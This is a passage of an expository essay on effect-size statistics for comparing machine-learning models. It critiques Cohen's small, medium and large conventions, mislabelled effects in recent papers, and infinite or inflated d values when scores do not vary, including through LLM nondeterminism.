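Autorank also prints a label beside each effect size, such as "negligible", "small" or "large". These labels go back to Jacob Cohen's *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences* (1988 edition), which calls a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The book has been cited almost 200,000 times, according to *Denouncing the use of field-specific effect size distributions to inform magnitude* (Panzarella, Beribisky and Cribbie, 2021). A's lead over B has a d of 1.86, more than twice Cohen's value for a large effect. But Cohen chose the three values to help researchers plan experiments, and they are a poor guide for judging results.

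### Default guesses

Before an experiment, a researcher can calculate how many observations a test needs for a good chance of detecting an effect. The calculation requires the size of the effect, which the experiment is usually meant to measure. Cohen offered his values as default guesses for that size. His *A power primer* (1992) lists the sample sizes that give an 80% chance of a significant result in eight common tests. To compare two means, a researcher needs 393 observations per group if the effect is small, 64 if medium and 26 if large.

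Cohen (1990) recalls being surprised that a test with 30 people per group had only a 47% chance of detecting a medium effect. For a fellow student who deliberately used only 20 per group, the chance was 33%. In 1962 Cohen checked a volume of a psychology journal for this problem. He worked through 72 articles containing 4,829 tests, according to Replication Index's *Reader’s Digest*. He could not know the true size of every effect, so he assumed the same few sizes for all the tests. On average, the studies had slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium effect.

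Cohen wanted a medium effect to be one that a careful observer could see with the naked eye. He set a small effect noticeably below that but not so low as to be trivial, and a large effect as far above medium as small was below it. Only the medium value therefore has its own justification. Cohen also later changed the small and large values, which were 0.25 and 1.0 in his 1962 survey.

Cohen's examples are mostly about height and intelligence. The difference in average height is small between 15- and 16-year-old girls, medium between 14- and 18-year-olds, and large between 13- and 18-year-olds. On the intelligence test he used in 1962, a medium effect was 8 IQ points.

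Cohen warns that what counts as "small", "medium" or "large" depends on the field, and even on the content and method of a particular study. He recommends his values for these terms "only when no better basis for estimating the index is available".

Later users applied Cohen's values to results after the experiment, and they treated his typical sizes as boundaries between categories. In the popular version that Panzarella and colleagues describe, any d from 0.2 to 0.5 is small, so a d of 0.45 counts as "small" although it is much closer to Cohen's medium effect (0.5) than to his small one (0.2).

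The appeal to the naked eye is also hard to apply to machine-learning models. People see differences in height every day, but nobody has an intuitive sense of how much accuracy varies between training runs. The label also depends on the unit of analysis. A's lead is "large" when the unit is the training run, but it falls below the threshold for "small" when the unit is the test question or the dataset.

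### The same effect under different labels

Cohen proposed values for other statistics too, and they do not agree with those for d. For two groups of equal size, a correlation r between group membership and score converts to d by

d = 2r/√(1 − r²).

A medium correlation of 0.3 converts to d = 0.6/√0.91 = 0.63, and a large correlation of 0.5 converts to d = 1/√0.75 = 1.15. The table also includes f, from the analysis of variance, and f², from regression. With two groups of equal size, f is half of d.

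| Statistic | Small, medium, large | The same values as d |
|---|---|---|
| d | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 |
| r | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.20, 0.63, 1.15 |
| f | 0.1, 0.25, 0.4 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 |
| f² | 0.02, 0.15, 0.35 | 0.28, 0.77, 1.18 |

A difference of one standard deviation is therefore large if the researcher reports d, but only medium if they run a regression on the same data. The sample size needed for an 80% chance of detecting a "medium" effect also varies, from 128 observations in total using the value for d to about 85 using r and about 55 using f².

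The inconsistency also appears in the share of the variation in scores that the groups explain. East Carolina University's *Cohen's Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects* gives this share as 25% for a large correlation, 16% for a large d and 14% for a large f. The last two figures should both be 14%, because a d of 0.8 is equivalent to an f of 0.4.

The mismatch between r and d is partly justified when the two groups come from splitting a continuous variable. If a researcher splits one of two normally distributed variables at its median into a high and a low group, the correlation shrinks by about a fifth. A correlation of 0.3 then corresponds to a d of 0.49, and one of 0.5 to a d of 0.87, which are close to Cohen's values. This conversion makes sense for traits such as anxiety, which psychologists often split this way, but it doesn't apply to comparing two models, because there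 is no continuous variable running from B to A.

The usual cut-offs for Cliff's delta have a similar problem. Researchers commonly call a delta small from 0.147, medium from 0.33 and large from 0.474. These odd figures are the non-overlap percentages in Cohen's book. If two normal curves have the same spread and their means are d standard deviations apart, the non-overlap is the share of their combined area that lies under only one of them:

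non-overlap = (2Φ(d/2) − 1)/Φ(d/2).

For d = 0.8, Φ(0.4) is 0.655, so the non-overlap is 0.311/0.655 = 0.474. Cliff's delta for the same curves has a different formula, 2Φ(d/√2) − 1.

| d | Non-overlap | Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.147 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.330 | 0.28 |
| 0.8 | 0.474 | 0.43 |

The match with the middle column is too exact to be a coincidence. Whoever first used these figures for delta borrowed them from a different quantity. The resulting cut-offs are stricter than Cohen's, corresponding to a d of 0.26, 0.60 and 0.90. For example, if d is 0.85, delta is about 0.45, so the effect is large by Cohen's cut-offs but medium by those for delta.

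With few runs, all these labels are also very noisy. If two models are equally good and each has three runs with no ties, delta will be "large" in either direction in 40% of experiments. It can never be "small", because none of its possible sizes (0.11, 0.33, 0.56, 0.78 and 1) falls in that range. If the scores are normal, a d of at least 0.8 in either direction occurs in 38% of such experiments, and in 24% with five runs per model.

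### Cut-offs from a field's own results

Some psychologists have tried to replace Cohen's values with figures from their own field. James Hemphill started this in 2003 by ranking correlations from 380 studies of psychological assessment and treatment and dividing them into thirds. The lowest third ended at 0.2 and the middle third at 0.3, so he proposed calling correlations above 0.3 large, whereas Cohen had required 0.5. Others have since proposed values for clinical psychology (d = 0.25, 0.41 and 0.70), social psychology and research on ageing.

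Panzarella and colleagues looked at peer-reviewed articles citing three of these proposals and found that 323 (62.5%) applied the proposed cut-offs directly to their own results. They think this is a mistake, for two main reasons.

One objection to ranking published effects by size is that the ranking does not show whether an effect matters. In a field where no treatment works well, the best treatment would still have a "large" effect. In an experiment cited to support this objection, people looked at scatterplots without being told what the data were about. The weakest correlation they considered meaningful was 0.3, which is where Hemphill's large effects begin. The same result gives some support to Cohen's choice of 0.3 for a medium correlation.

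The other objection is publication bias. Journals prefer significant results, so published effects tend to be too large. Cut-offs based on them will be too high, by an amount that varies between fields.

Both objections apply to machine learning, for example to the threshold of 0.75 that Bouthillier and colleagues based on published improvements.

Panzarella and colleagues go too far when they write that there is no valid rationale for the approach. They concede that it is useful to know how large effects in a field tend to be. A researcher planning an experiment can get a much better guess than 0.5 by taking past effects from the same field and reducing them somewhat to allow for publication bias. The cut-offs are defensible for the purpose Cohen intended, but not as a measure of importance.

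### Judging an effect by its consequences

The standard example of a tiny but important effect is a 1980s trial of aspirin. Of about 11,000 doctors taking aspirin, 104 had a heart attack, against 189 of about 11,000 taking a placebo. East Carolina University gives the correlation as 0.034, about a third of what Cohen called a small effect, and the share of variance explained as 0.12%. Yet aspirin cut heart attacks by 45%, and the researchers considered it unethical to keep doctors on the placebo.

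An effect that is large by the usual guidelines can also matter little in practice. In the 1990s researchers reported a very large effect, by those guidelines, for Success for All, a reading programme in high-poverty schools. Panzarella and colleagues recount that the pupils' academic performance did not meaningfully improve, and that a later independent study found them doing worse than a control group. The first researchers had measured a poor substitute for the outcome that mattered. A large gain on a benchmark that has little to do with a model's use would be misleading in the same way.

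Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, recommend judging an effect against well-understood effects or by its concrete consequences. They consider it misleading to square a correlation, which turns the aspirin effect into 0.12% of variance. They argue that a correlation of 0.05 is very small for explaining a single event but may have consequences "in the not-very-long run" as events accumulate.

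This works well for A and B. Someone who asks 20 questions a week would get one fewer wrong answer from A than from B every five or six weeks, and probably wouldn't notice. A service that answers a million questions a day would make 9,000 fewer mistakes daily with A. The difference is 0.9 points in both cases, and d is also the same, so no single label for d could fit both.

Funder and Ozer nevertheless propose their own scale, on which a correlation of 0.1 (a d of 0.20) is small, 0.2 (0.41) is medium and 0.3 (0.63) is large. They add that a correlation of 0.4 (a d of 0.87) or more in psychology is likely to be a gross overestimate. Unlike Cohen's, their scale comes with claims about what effects of each size can do, but those claims concern differences between people. A d based on training runs is often far above 0.87 simply because one model's runs differ much less than people do.

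### Labels in machine-learning papers

Three recent papers give three different scales for d, each presented as standard:

| Paper | Small | Medium | Large | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | below 0.5 | from 0.5 | from 0.8 | from 1.2 |
| Pawar and colleagues | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | from 1.2 |
| Yeom and colleagues | below 0.2 | about 0.5 | above 0.8 | above 1.5 |

Cohen had no "very large" category. A d of 1.3 is "very large" in the first two papers and "large" in the third. A d of 0.1 is "small" in the first and third papers but falls below Cohen's threshold for "small".

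Ali, Liò and Vicary (2025), in *Algebraic Priors for Approximately Equivariant Networks*, describe their scale as common in machine learning and cite a conference tutorial for it. They propose a training method for image classifiers that should cope with rotated or reflected images, and compare it with existing methods, using three runs each. Here are four of their comparisons on pairs of handwritten digits, for a version of the task with quarter-turn rotations:

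| Rival method | Lead over rival (points) | Rival's standard deviation (points) | d | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSCNN | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | large |
| RPP | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.4 | small |
| CNN | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.0 | very large |
| SCNN | 43.1 | 0.8 | 68.2 | very large |

Leads of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 points get three different labels, and leads of 0.8 and 43.1 points get the same label. The labels mostly reflect how much the scores varied over three runs. Elsewhere in the paper, d reaches 133.8.

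Ali and colleagues write that they use d to "quantify the significance of our gains", but a "very large" effect can fail to be statistically significant. With three runs per model, a d of 2.0 gives t = 2.45 and p of about 0.07 in an unpaired test, and d has to reach about 2.3 to be significant at the 0.05 level. If two models were equally good, about 22% of such experiments would still give a "very large" d in one direction or the other.

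In *IMDMR*, Pawar, Patil and colleagues (2025) go further and treat d as a measure of practical importance. Their system retrieves facts for a chatbot from a user's past conversations. They compare it with existing systems, report values of d from 4.5 to 11.3, and conclude that these indicate "very large practical significance".

One of those values, 4.7, is for recognising what the user intends. The system's accuracy on that task is 16.7%, against 13.3% for the best rival, so it gets five out of six intentions wrong. Another, 4.5, is for an overall score whose formula multiplies the full system's result by 1.5 but not the rivals' results. Dividing by a standard deviation does not remove that bias. The printed scores do not match the formula with or without the multiplier. The paper also gives a different range of d, from 2.1 to 3.4, for what appears to be the same comparison.

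Pawar and colleagues also label a loss "negligible" when it is a medium effect on their own scale. Their finished system was worse at recognising intentions than a simulated version of itself, with a d of −0.7. They probably compared the negative number with the cut-offs without first removing the sign.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, use d more sensibly. They studied questions on which a language model gave the right answer a fair amount of probability, and compared those it got wrong with those it got right. For each question, they took the highest probability the model gave to the opening of any one wording of the right answer. This averaged 0.26 for the questions it got wrong and 0.78 for those it got right, with a d of 2.98. Because they report both averages, a reader can see the size of the gap without a label such as "large".

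### From labels to decisions

Readers can ignore a label in a table, but some software also uses Cohen's values to decide whether two methods are equivalent. *Autorank* offers a Bayesian analysis that calculates the probability that one method is better than another, worse or practically the same. It counts two methods as practically the same if their difference falls within a region of practical equivalence, a range around zero where differences are too small to matter. By default, this region extends 0.1 standard deviations either side of zero. The documentation justifies this as half of a small effect, following a suggestion by the psychologists John Kruschke and Torrin Liddell.

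The reasoning starts with an effect that a careful observer can see, moves to a noticeably smaller one, halves that, and uses the result to judge two algorithms. No step accounts for how much a difference in accuracy matters.

The width of the region also depends on the choice of data. With a standard deviation of 0.485 points between training runs, the region extends 0.05 points either side of zero, and A's lead of 0.9 is far outside it. But Autorank is mainly used to compare methods over many datasets. With a standard deviation of 10 points between datasets, the region would extend a full point either side and include the same lead. A researcher could therefore make two methods "equivalent" by adding some very easy and very hard datasets. Users can avoid this by setting a fixed range in the units of the metric, which Autorank allows, but they have to know to do so.

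Autorank's labels are also fragile. In the sample output that apparently confuses Cliff's delta with gamma, the difference between the first and third sets of scores is labeled "negligible" (0.136) in one part and "small" (0.308) in another.

Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, instead derives a threshold from the design of the experiment. His method ranks algorithms by how many datasets each one wins, and he did not want trivial leads to count as wins. On one dataset, two algorithms had mean accuracies of 52.5% and 52.4% over four folds. Each won two folds, and their standard deviations between folds were 1.8 and 2.9 points. Wainer treats such a result as a tie, because an algorithm wins a dataset only if d, calculated from the fold scores, is above 0.4.

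The figure of 0.4 comes from a power calculation. Wainer considers a false win as bad as a missed one and accepts a 30% risk of each. With those risks, a test needs at least 30 scores per algorithm to detect a d of 0.4 (or 15 if the folds are paired). Cross-validation usually has 3 to 10 folds, too few to reliably detect differences of 0.4 or less, so little is lost by calling them ties.

This argument is better than an appeal to convention because anyone can check it and redo it for another design. But it shows only that 0.4 is not too high. The same calculation gives a detectable d of about 0.7 for ten folds and 1.0 for five. If two algorithms were equally good and the fold scores were independent, one of them would still "win" with a d above 0.4 in about 38% of comparisons with ten folds and 55% with five, well above the 30% that Wainer accepts. In his tests, the threshold did little to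 correct the method's overconfidence.

Wainer also allows a threshold of 0.2 for ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation, because they produce 100 scores. The scores are not independent, so a threshold that treats them as 100 separate results is too low. Even a correct threshold of this kind would only separate leads that the experiment can detect from those it can't, and a team would still have to decide whether a detectable lead is worth having.

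### Are the conventions any use for planning?

Cohen defended the values by arguing that a researcher who knows nothing about the size of an effect still has to choose a sample size. Basing that choice on a rough guess at the effect is better than copying the number of runs from the last paper.

Suppose a researcher plans to compare A and B, assumes a medium effect, and calculates that each model needs 64 runs. The team that may switch to A wants to detect a gain of at least half a point. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.485 points, half a point is a d of 1.03, and 16 runs per model are enough for an unpaired test. Assuming a medium effect would therefore waste 96 training runs across the two models. If the standard deviation were 2 points, half a point would be a d of 0.25, and the researcher would need about 250 runs per model and would probably miss the gain with only 64.

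The convention leads to the wrong number in both cases because it sets the difference to detect in units of standard deviation, whereas the team cares about points of accuracy. Researchers can usually estimate the spread of scores from earlier papers or by training a few pilot copies. A pilot of five runs per model gives an imprecise estimate. In the example, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 0.33 to 0.93 points, which puts the required number of runs between 8 and 55. But this is the number of runs needed to detect a given difference in points of accuracy, and a cautious researcher can plan for the upper end of the range.

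The conventions work better as a common yardstick for many experiments at once, which is how Cohen used them in 1962. An unpaired test has about a 12% chance of detecting an effect of 0.8 with three runs per model, and about a 20% chance with five. A reviewer can therefore see that such experiments will miss most effects of that size without knowing the true difference between any two models. This yardstick can be too pessimistic for machine learning, where it is not unusual for two models to differ by two standard deviations of the variation between runs. For a particular experiment, a researcher should calculate the number of runs from the smallest difference that would matter and the best available estimate of the spread.

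## When scores barely vary: inflated, infinite and undefined values of d

The value of d has no upper limit, although scales for interpreting it usually end at "very large". Suppose A and B kept their mean accuracies of 81.5% and 80.6%, but every run's score was ten times closer to its model's mean. A's scores would lie between 81.43 and 81.56, and B's between 80.55 and 80.66. A would still lead by 0.9 points, but the pooled standard deviation would fall from 0.485 to 0.0485 points, so d would rise from 1.86 to 18.6. A d of 0.8, Cohen's value for a large effect, would then correspond to a lead of only 0.04 points, or four test questions in 10,000.

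The spread can also look small by chance. With three pairs of runs and normally distributed differences, the sample standard deviation of the differences is less than half the true value in about 22% of experiments. This makes d_z, the paired version of d, roughly twice as large or more.

### Huge values of d from small and large differences

In *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule*, Berlenko and Krinkin (2026) compared two rules for turning a robot's sensor readings into a map, which gives the probability that each cell of the floor is occupied. They ran both rules with the same 15 seeds in three simulated conditions and used three metrics in each. The Bayesian rule scored better in all 15 runs of all nine comparisons. The absolute values of d_z ranged from 4.6 to 14.9, but the raw differences were only 0.001 to 0.070 on scales from 0 to 1.

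The results for one metric, the share of cells that each rule classified correctly, show how little these values of d reveal about size:

| Condition | Difference in accuracy | d_z |
|---|---|---|
| One robot | 0.0013 | 13.51 |
| Three robots | 0.0105 | 6.14 |
| Three robots, noisier sensors | 0.0094 | 6.03 |

The lead was eight times larger with three robots than with one, but d_z was less than half as large. With one robot, the differences between paired runs had a standard deviation of only about 0.0001.

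In five of the nine comparisons, including all three in the table, Berlenko and Krinkin also found the rules statistically equivalent, meaning the difference was smaller than a margin they considered negligible. The margin for accuracy was 0.02. To see whether the differences mattered, they planned routes between 500 pairs of points on both maps. The planner succeeded equally often on both, and the routes differed by an average of 0.62 cells, or about six centimetres.

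Even a d_z of 14.9 did not settle which rule was better. It was calculated for the Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities), on which the Bayesian rule was better by 0.0056. A fair comparison requires both rules to respond equally strongly to a single sensor reading, and there is more than one way to match them. When Berlenko and Krinkin matched them with a different formula, Dempster's rule had the better Brier score in all 15 runs, by 0.008. The standard deviation across seeds does not include variation from the choice of formula, so even a very large d cannot show that the direction of the difference would hold under another formula.

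A huge d can also accompany a large difference. Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, instructed teams of language-model agents to be unkind, uncooperative and distrustful. They measured the share of the agents' communication made up of questions, disagreements and suggestions rather than acknowledgments. For teams running on GPT-4o, this share rose from 0.44 to 0.93. The standard deviations were 0.042 and 0.037, so d was −12.39 (negative because they subtracted the disagreeable teams' score from the baseline).

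Because this value was so extreme, they also calculated Glass's delta, which divides by the baseline's standard deviation, and Cliff's delta, the proportion of comparisons won minus the proportion lost. Glass's delta was −11.58, but this offers little reassurance because the baseline's standard deviation was just as small as the pooled one. Cliff's delta was −1.00, so every disagreeable team scored higher than every baseline team. It was also −1.00 for teams running on Grok-3, although their d was −6.92. Those teams' share rose from 0.44 to 0.93, so almost the same change produced a d little more than half as large.

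The two averages, 0.44 and 0.93, are the best evidence that the change was large, since a difference almost 400 times smaller produced a d_z of 13.51 in the map experiment. This large change in communication had little effect on GPT-4o's coding work. The average number of completed milestones went from 10.9 to 9.5, which was not a significant difference.

*Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026), which tested a conversational system that helps people write prompts, reports a d of 9.69 for the completeness of the prompts' structure using the pooled standard deviation, and 5.38 using the standard deviation of the paired differences. For the participants' workload, the pooled version is the smaller effect, at −2.60 compared with −3.95 for the paired one. The study therefore treats the number of participants who changed in the same direction as its main evidence, because a small denominator cannot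 inflate a count. This is sensible, but there were only four participants, and all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight. The raw difference in completeness, with a bootstrap interval of 41 to 57 percentage points, is more informative, although an interval from so few people is probably too narrow.

### When the standard deviation is zero

If the spread is zero, some versions of d do not give a number. In the five variations on the example below, "as before" means the five original scores.

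| Scores | d (pooled) | Glass's delta (B as baseline) | d_z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both score 81.5 on every run | 0/0 | 0/0 | 0/0 |
| A always scores 81.5, B always scores 80.6 | 0.9/0 | 0.9/0 | 0.9/0 |
| A always scores 81.5, B varies as before | 2.88 | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| A varies as before, B always scores 80.6 | 2.43 | 0.9/0 | 1.72 |
| B varies as before, A scores exactly 0.9 higher on every split | 2.04 | 2.04 | 0.9/0 |

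Any number multiplied by zero is zero, so every value of d would satisfy d = 0/0 and none would satisfy d = 0.9/0, although software often prints "infinity" for the second. The t statistic fails in the same way because it divides by a standard error calculated from the same standard deviation.

If only one model's scores have no spread, the pooled d is still defined. With equal numbers of runs, the pooled standard deviation is the other model's standard deviation divided by √2. If A's scores did not vary, its d would therefore rise from 1.86 to 2.88 with no change in the means. Glass's delta is defined only if the baseline is the model whose scores vary.

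In a study by Keluskar and colleagues, a language model rated the quality of teams' code from 1 to 5. All the GPT-4o baseline teams got a 1, and the disagreeable teams averaged 1.10 with a standard deviation of 0.32, which is what nine 1s and a single 2 would give. The pooled d is about 0.44, close to Cohen's benchmark of 0.5 for a medium effect, even though it comes from a single rating that was one point higher. Glass's delta is undefined because it divides by the baseline's standard deviation, which is zero.

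When the paired difference is constant, d can still be calculated but d_z cannot. Wang points out that the paired variance can fall to zero when two models' scores are perfectly correlated. If the unit is a test question and each answer is either right or wrong, perfect correlation means that both models get the same questions right and the same questions wrong. The mean difference is then also zero, so d_z is 0/0.

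Rounding errors can turn a standard deviation of zero into a tiny positive number. In the last row of the table, A's scores are 81.0, 81.8, 81.3, 82.1 and 81.3. 64-bit arithmetic can't store most of these decimals exactly, so the five computed differences from B are not quite equal. Their standard deviation comes out at about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵, and d_z at about 140 trillion. A program that only checks whether the standard deviation is exactly zero would print this number.

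Switching to Akinshin's gamma makes the problem more common, because the median absolute deviation is zero whenever more than half of the values are equal. It is zero for the scores 80.8, 81.5, 81.5, 81.5 and 82.1, although their standard deviation is 0.46.

### Why scores stop varying

A common cause is greedy decoding, in which a model always produces its most probable next word or action. In *The Latent Bridge* (Li and Shi, 2026), a fast model played Atari games with advice from a slower one, sent either as text or as a learned numerical signal called the latent bridge. Each method played 12 episodes per game. Under greedy decoding, 22 of the 45 average scores in the full results have a printed standard deviation of zero.

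In one version of the game Q*bert, the text method scored 125 in all 12 episodes and the latent bridge scored 50 in all 12. But 12 copies of one episode are only one observation, as in Lazic's example of the repeatedly measured rats. Li and Shi also let the fast model choose actions at random according to their probabilities. The temperature controls how much chance the less probable actions get. Calculating d from their means and standard deviations gives:

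| How the model chose actions | Text | Latent bridge | d in favour of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable | 125 ± 0 | 50 ± 0 | 75/0 |
| At random, temperature 0.5 | 139.6 ± 66.5 | 125.0 ± 66.9 | 0.22 |
| At random, temperature 1.0 | 87.5 ± 65.0 | 250.0 ± 155.8 | −1.36 |

An apparently infinite advantage for text becomes a negligible one at a temperature of 0.5 and a clear disadvantage at 1.0.

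Fixed environments have a similar effect. In the single-robot map simulation, the robot always patrolled the same kind of route around the edge of the floor, so the results could vary little between seeds.

Scores barely vary when a task is so hard or so easy that nearly all of them sit at the floor or ceiling of the scale. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, simulated social networks of 100 language-model agents with different mixes of personalities. In one task the agents had to choose the better of two job candidates. The facts they all shared favoured the weaker candidate, and the facts favouring the better one were scattered among them. With some models almost every agent chose wrongly whatever the mix of personalities, so the difference between conditions was exactly zero in many comparisons. The task was too hard for those models to show whether personality affects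 such decisions. With Qwen2.5-7B, about three-quarters or more of the choices were correct and the scores showed ordinary variation.

Rounding can remove any remaining spread. B's five scores from the start of this section all become 81% when rounded to whole percentages. A test with only 100 questions has much the same effect, because accuracy can only change in steps of one percentage point.

### Zero spread in a few runs

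Results that are identical in a sample could still vary in further attempts. If a model's true failure rate is f, it succeeds in ten attempts out of ten with probability (1 − f)¹⁰. That probability is 5% when f is 0.26, so after ten successes the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% at 95% confidence. After five identical results, the limit on the rate of different outcomes is 45%. Lowering it to 1% requires about 300 identical results. These calculations assume independent attempts, so repeating one deterministic run 300 times would not help.

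Language models' outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, the setting that should always select the most probable word. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and two sizes of Llama 3 ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by as much as 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. On 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the questions, and it did not produce identical text in all ten runs for any question.

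The variation comes at least partly from the way companies run the models. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, explain that a server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, the order can affect the last digits. In 64-bit arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two candidate words have almost equal probabilities, such a difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

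Messina and Scotta propose measuring this as a "background temperature", the temperature at which an ideal system would vary as much as the real one does at temperature zero. They suggest repeating each prompt at least 50 times while varying the batch size, server load and hardware. A researcher who sends ten requests in quick succession may see no variation because the conditions barely changed. Likewise, when Atil and colleagues ran the smaller Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, its output was deterministic, which would be a poor guide to its behavior on a commercial server.

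### The bootstrap and d

Resampling makes the problem worse, because a resample can have no spread even when the original data vary. Suppose a researcher has three paired differences, all with different values, and draws three with replacement. Of the 27 equally likely resamples, three consist of one value repeated three times, so one resample in nine has a standard deviation of zero. If all three differences are positive, d_z is infinite in those 11% of resamples, and the upper end of a 95% percentile interval is therefore infinite too.

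With five runs the failure is less obvious. A's leads over B were 1.1, 1.0, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1 points. Of the 3,125 possible resamples, 35 have no spread, so their d_z is infinite. Another 80 contain four leads of 1.1 and one of 1.0, which gives a d_z of 24.1. The 95% bootstrap interval for d_z runs from 1.8 to 24.1, whereas the exact method gave 0.85 to 5.3. Discarding the 35 infinite values does not change the upper end.

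The estimate of d from a small sample is already too large in magnitude on average, and the bootstrap interval stretches even further from zero. The bootstrap intervals that Keluskar and colleagues report are lopsided in this way. For Grok-3, d was −6.92 and the interval runs from −12.74 to −5.36. The exact method is the better choice for calculating an interval for d from a few runs, but neither method can produce one when the scores have no spread.

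### Leaving d out

Two papers from 2026 handle zero spread by not reporting d. In a table of comparisons, Bin Tareaf leaves the effect size and p-values empty in 33 rows where the paired difference was zero for every seed. The difference is given as 0.000, with a note that the missing quantity is "undefined rather than unknown". This is the best way to present 0/0, because the reader can see what happened and why. But a meta-analyst who averages only the filled cells would leave out 33 differences of zero and probably overestimate the typical effect.

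Li and Shi report d only when both standard deviations are positive. Under greedy decoding, the printed standard deviations allow a d for only 4 of the 15 comparisons between text and the latent bridge. The rule is stricter than the mathematics requires, because a pooled d is defined even if only one method's scores vary. In the game Seaquest, for example, the latent bridge scored 80 in every episode and text averaged 63 with a standard deviation of 12, which gives a d of 2.0. The rule excludes this d, which would have been misleading because text was slightly ahead, though not significantly, when each method used its own best way of choosing actions.

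### Other remedies

The best solution is often to change the experiment so that the results can vary. Li and Shi did this by letting each method use whichever way of choosing actions had worked best on other seeds. The Q*bert scores became 185 for text and 146 for the latent bridge, and the difference was not significant. The latent bridge had seemed to win four of the seven games under greedy decoding, but it won only two here.

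The raw difference can always be computed, so Krishnamachari's advice to report it first still applies when d is unusable. But its interval across runs is misleading when neither model's score varies. If A always scores 81.5 and B always scores 80.6, the t interval runs from 0.9 to 0.9, which would imply perfect precision. It is better to write "A led by 0.9 points on all five runs, and neither model's score varied".

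When deterministic models take a fixed test, variation can be measured across questions instead of runs. Suppose A always answers 815 of 1,000 questions correctly and B always answers 806, with 40 questions that only A gets right and 31 that only B gets right. The per-question differences then have a standard deviation of 0.27. The standard error of the gap is 0.84 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.6. Across runs, d is 0.9/0, but B could easily come out ahead on a new set of similar questions. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of questions, but not from retraining the models.

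This method also fails if the models agree on every question, since all the differences are then zero. But the reasoning about ten successes out of ten still applies. With no disagreements in 1,000 questions, the true rate of disagreement could be up to 0.3%, so the gap in accuracy is unlikely to exceed 0.3 percentage points in either direction.

Order-based measures need no standard deviation, so they can't reach 140 trillion, but they don't reflect the size of a lead. Berlenko and Krinkin consider one of them, the number of runs won, a more intuitive measure of reliability than d. These measures also don't protect against counting one run many times, since the 12 identical episodes of Q*bert would give text a perfect score.

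Some programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, but the size of d then depends on the constant they choose. For a lead of 0.9 points with no spread, adding 0.01 gives a d of 90 and adding 0.001 gives 900. A more honest approach is to work out how much variation rounding could have hidden. If A's five scores all round to 81.5 and B's all round to 80.6, the pooled standard deviation of the unrounded scores cannot be more than 0.055, and d must be at least 16. This lower limit is correct, but the lead of 0.9 points is more useful.

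Writing zero in place of d is the worst remedy. For 0/0, the means are equal, but a zero hides the possibility that both models were stuck at a floor. A meta-analyst would also need a standard error for this zero, and the usual formula would give 0.63 with five runs per model, even though the data contain no information about the spread. For 0.9/0, a zero is false because the means differ. A program that returns zero whenever the standard deviation is zero would report no effect in Q*bert under greedy decoding, where one method scored 125 in every episode and the other scored 50.

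## Whether estimation should accompany tests or replace them

Nearly everyone in this debate wants researchers to give an interval for the difference between two models. They disagree about whether a significance test is still useful once the interval is reported.

### Three positions

Berrar would drop significance tests for comparing classifiers, and Bestgen agrees. Besides objecting to the p-value itself, Berrar argues that science and decision-making are different activities. He thinks scientists should estimate the size of a difference and argue for what it means, and readers can then accept or reject the argument. With a test, he says, the whole case depends on a single p-value and nobody has to think any further.

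Krishnamachari argues for "estimation first, testing second". Neumann et al. (2020), who compared classifiers on 50 datasets, also want the p-value reported with an effect size and the power of the test. The case for keeping the test alongside estimates is mostly practical, since it takes up one line and gives some protection against mistaking noise for an improvement.

Mayo (2019), in *P-value thresholds*, defends cut-offs more firmly. She was responding to editors, including the director of the American Statistical Association, who wanted researchers to stop calling results "statistically significant". She warns that pressure to publish can reward eye-catching claims that nobody has examined properly. A cut-off fixed in advance gives some protection against this, because it commits the researcher to not counting certain results in favour of the new model.

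Williams recommends Bayesian methods, following a 2017 tutorial by Benavoli and colleagues. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the true difference before anyone has seen the data. It combines the prior with the data to give a posterior, the updated distribution. If the prior favours no particular value, the posterior for the mean difference is a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, centred on the observed mean difference, with the standard error as its scale.

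For the five paired runs of A and B, the posterior for the true difference is centred at 0.9 points with a scale of 0.13. The probability that A is better is 99.9%, and the middle 95% of the posterior runs from 0.54 to 1.26, the same range as the paired confidence interval. A Bayesian may say that the true difference has a 95% probability of lying in that range. Most people wrongly read a confidence interval this way.

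Bayesian estimation requires a prior. A flat prior treats a lead of 30 points as no less plausible than a lead of 0.3, which no researcher believes, and anyone who chooses a more realistic prior has to defend it. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (Colling and Szűcs, 2018) describes the choice between frequentist and Bayesian methods as a choice between putting error control first, as frequentist tests and confidence intervals do, and measuring the relative strength of evidence, as Bayesian methods do.

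### Reading an interval as a test

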